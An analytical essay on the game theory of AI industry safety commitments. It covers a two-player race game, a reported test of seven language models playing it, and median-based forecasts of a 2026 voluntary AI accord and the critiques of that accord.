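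In the two-player version, a promise to be safe may not last because a player can gain by breaking it. If both players always choose safe development, each expects a payoff of about 59. If one chooses unsafe development just once and the other doesn't respond, it wins the whole prize unless it loses everything, and that risk is at most 18 percent even in the most dangerous version of the game. Its expected payoff is therefore more than 85. The players can't propose a rule or vote on one, and nothing enforces an agreement between them.

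Pham and colleagues tested seven models and found no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices reacted differently to their opponents and to being ahead or behind. Some could recall the rules but could not keep track of the state of the game, and their choices could change when the researchers described the same game differently. Simulations with language models are therefore doubtful evidence of what real companies would do.

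### Using the median as a forecast

The median is still a practical forecast because an analyst needs to know only which firm is in the middle and what it wants, which is much easier to estimate than every firm's discount factor and chance of proposing. The median also stays at 40 percent if the firms at the ends exaggerate, for example if A asks for 0 percent and E for 100. And in the example with an even chance of government action, all five firms would sign a voluntary accord only if the rule was close to 40.

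The accord is a reason to be cautious about relying on public positions. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post by AI Central, argues that the accord asks for less than any signatory had publicly demanded. If that were true, the result would lie below the lowest stated position, and so well below the median. The claim is probably too strong, given Zuckerberg's and Musk's reported views on regulation. It is better supported for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for slower development and for outside evaluators working inside the companies, and for OpenAI, which had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California.

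These companies may have asked for more than they wanted. But a company can also sincerely support a strict law and sign only a weak accord, because a law would bind its competitors and an accord might not. Its ideal point then depends on who else has to follow the rule, so an analyst can't use the median of the companies' positions on legislation to predict a voluntary agreement.

AI Central also argues that every signatory already had all four kinds of control in place, but the December commitment to hire an external auditor suggests that at least some companies still had work to do. Even so, the gap between the accord and what some signatories had asked for is more consistent with seeking terms everyone would sign than with a majority vote.

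The six companies have also agreed to "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Unless they adopt a voting rule and give companies a strong reason not to leave, a better forecast for those standards than the median outcome is the strictest text that the least willing signatory will accept. If Congress later turns the accord into law, the companies could no longer opt out, but legislators would cast the deciding votes.
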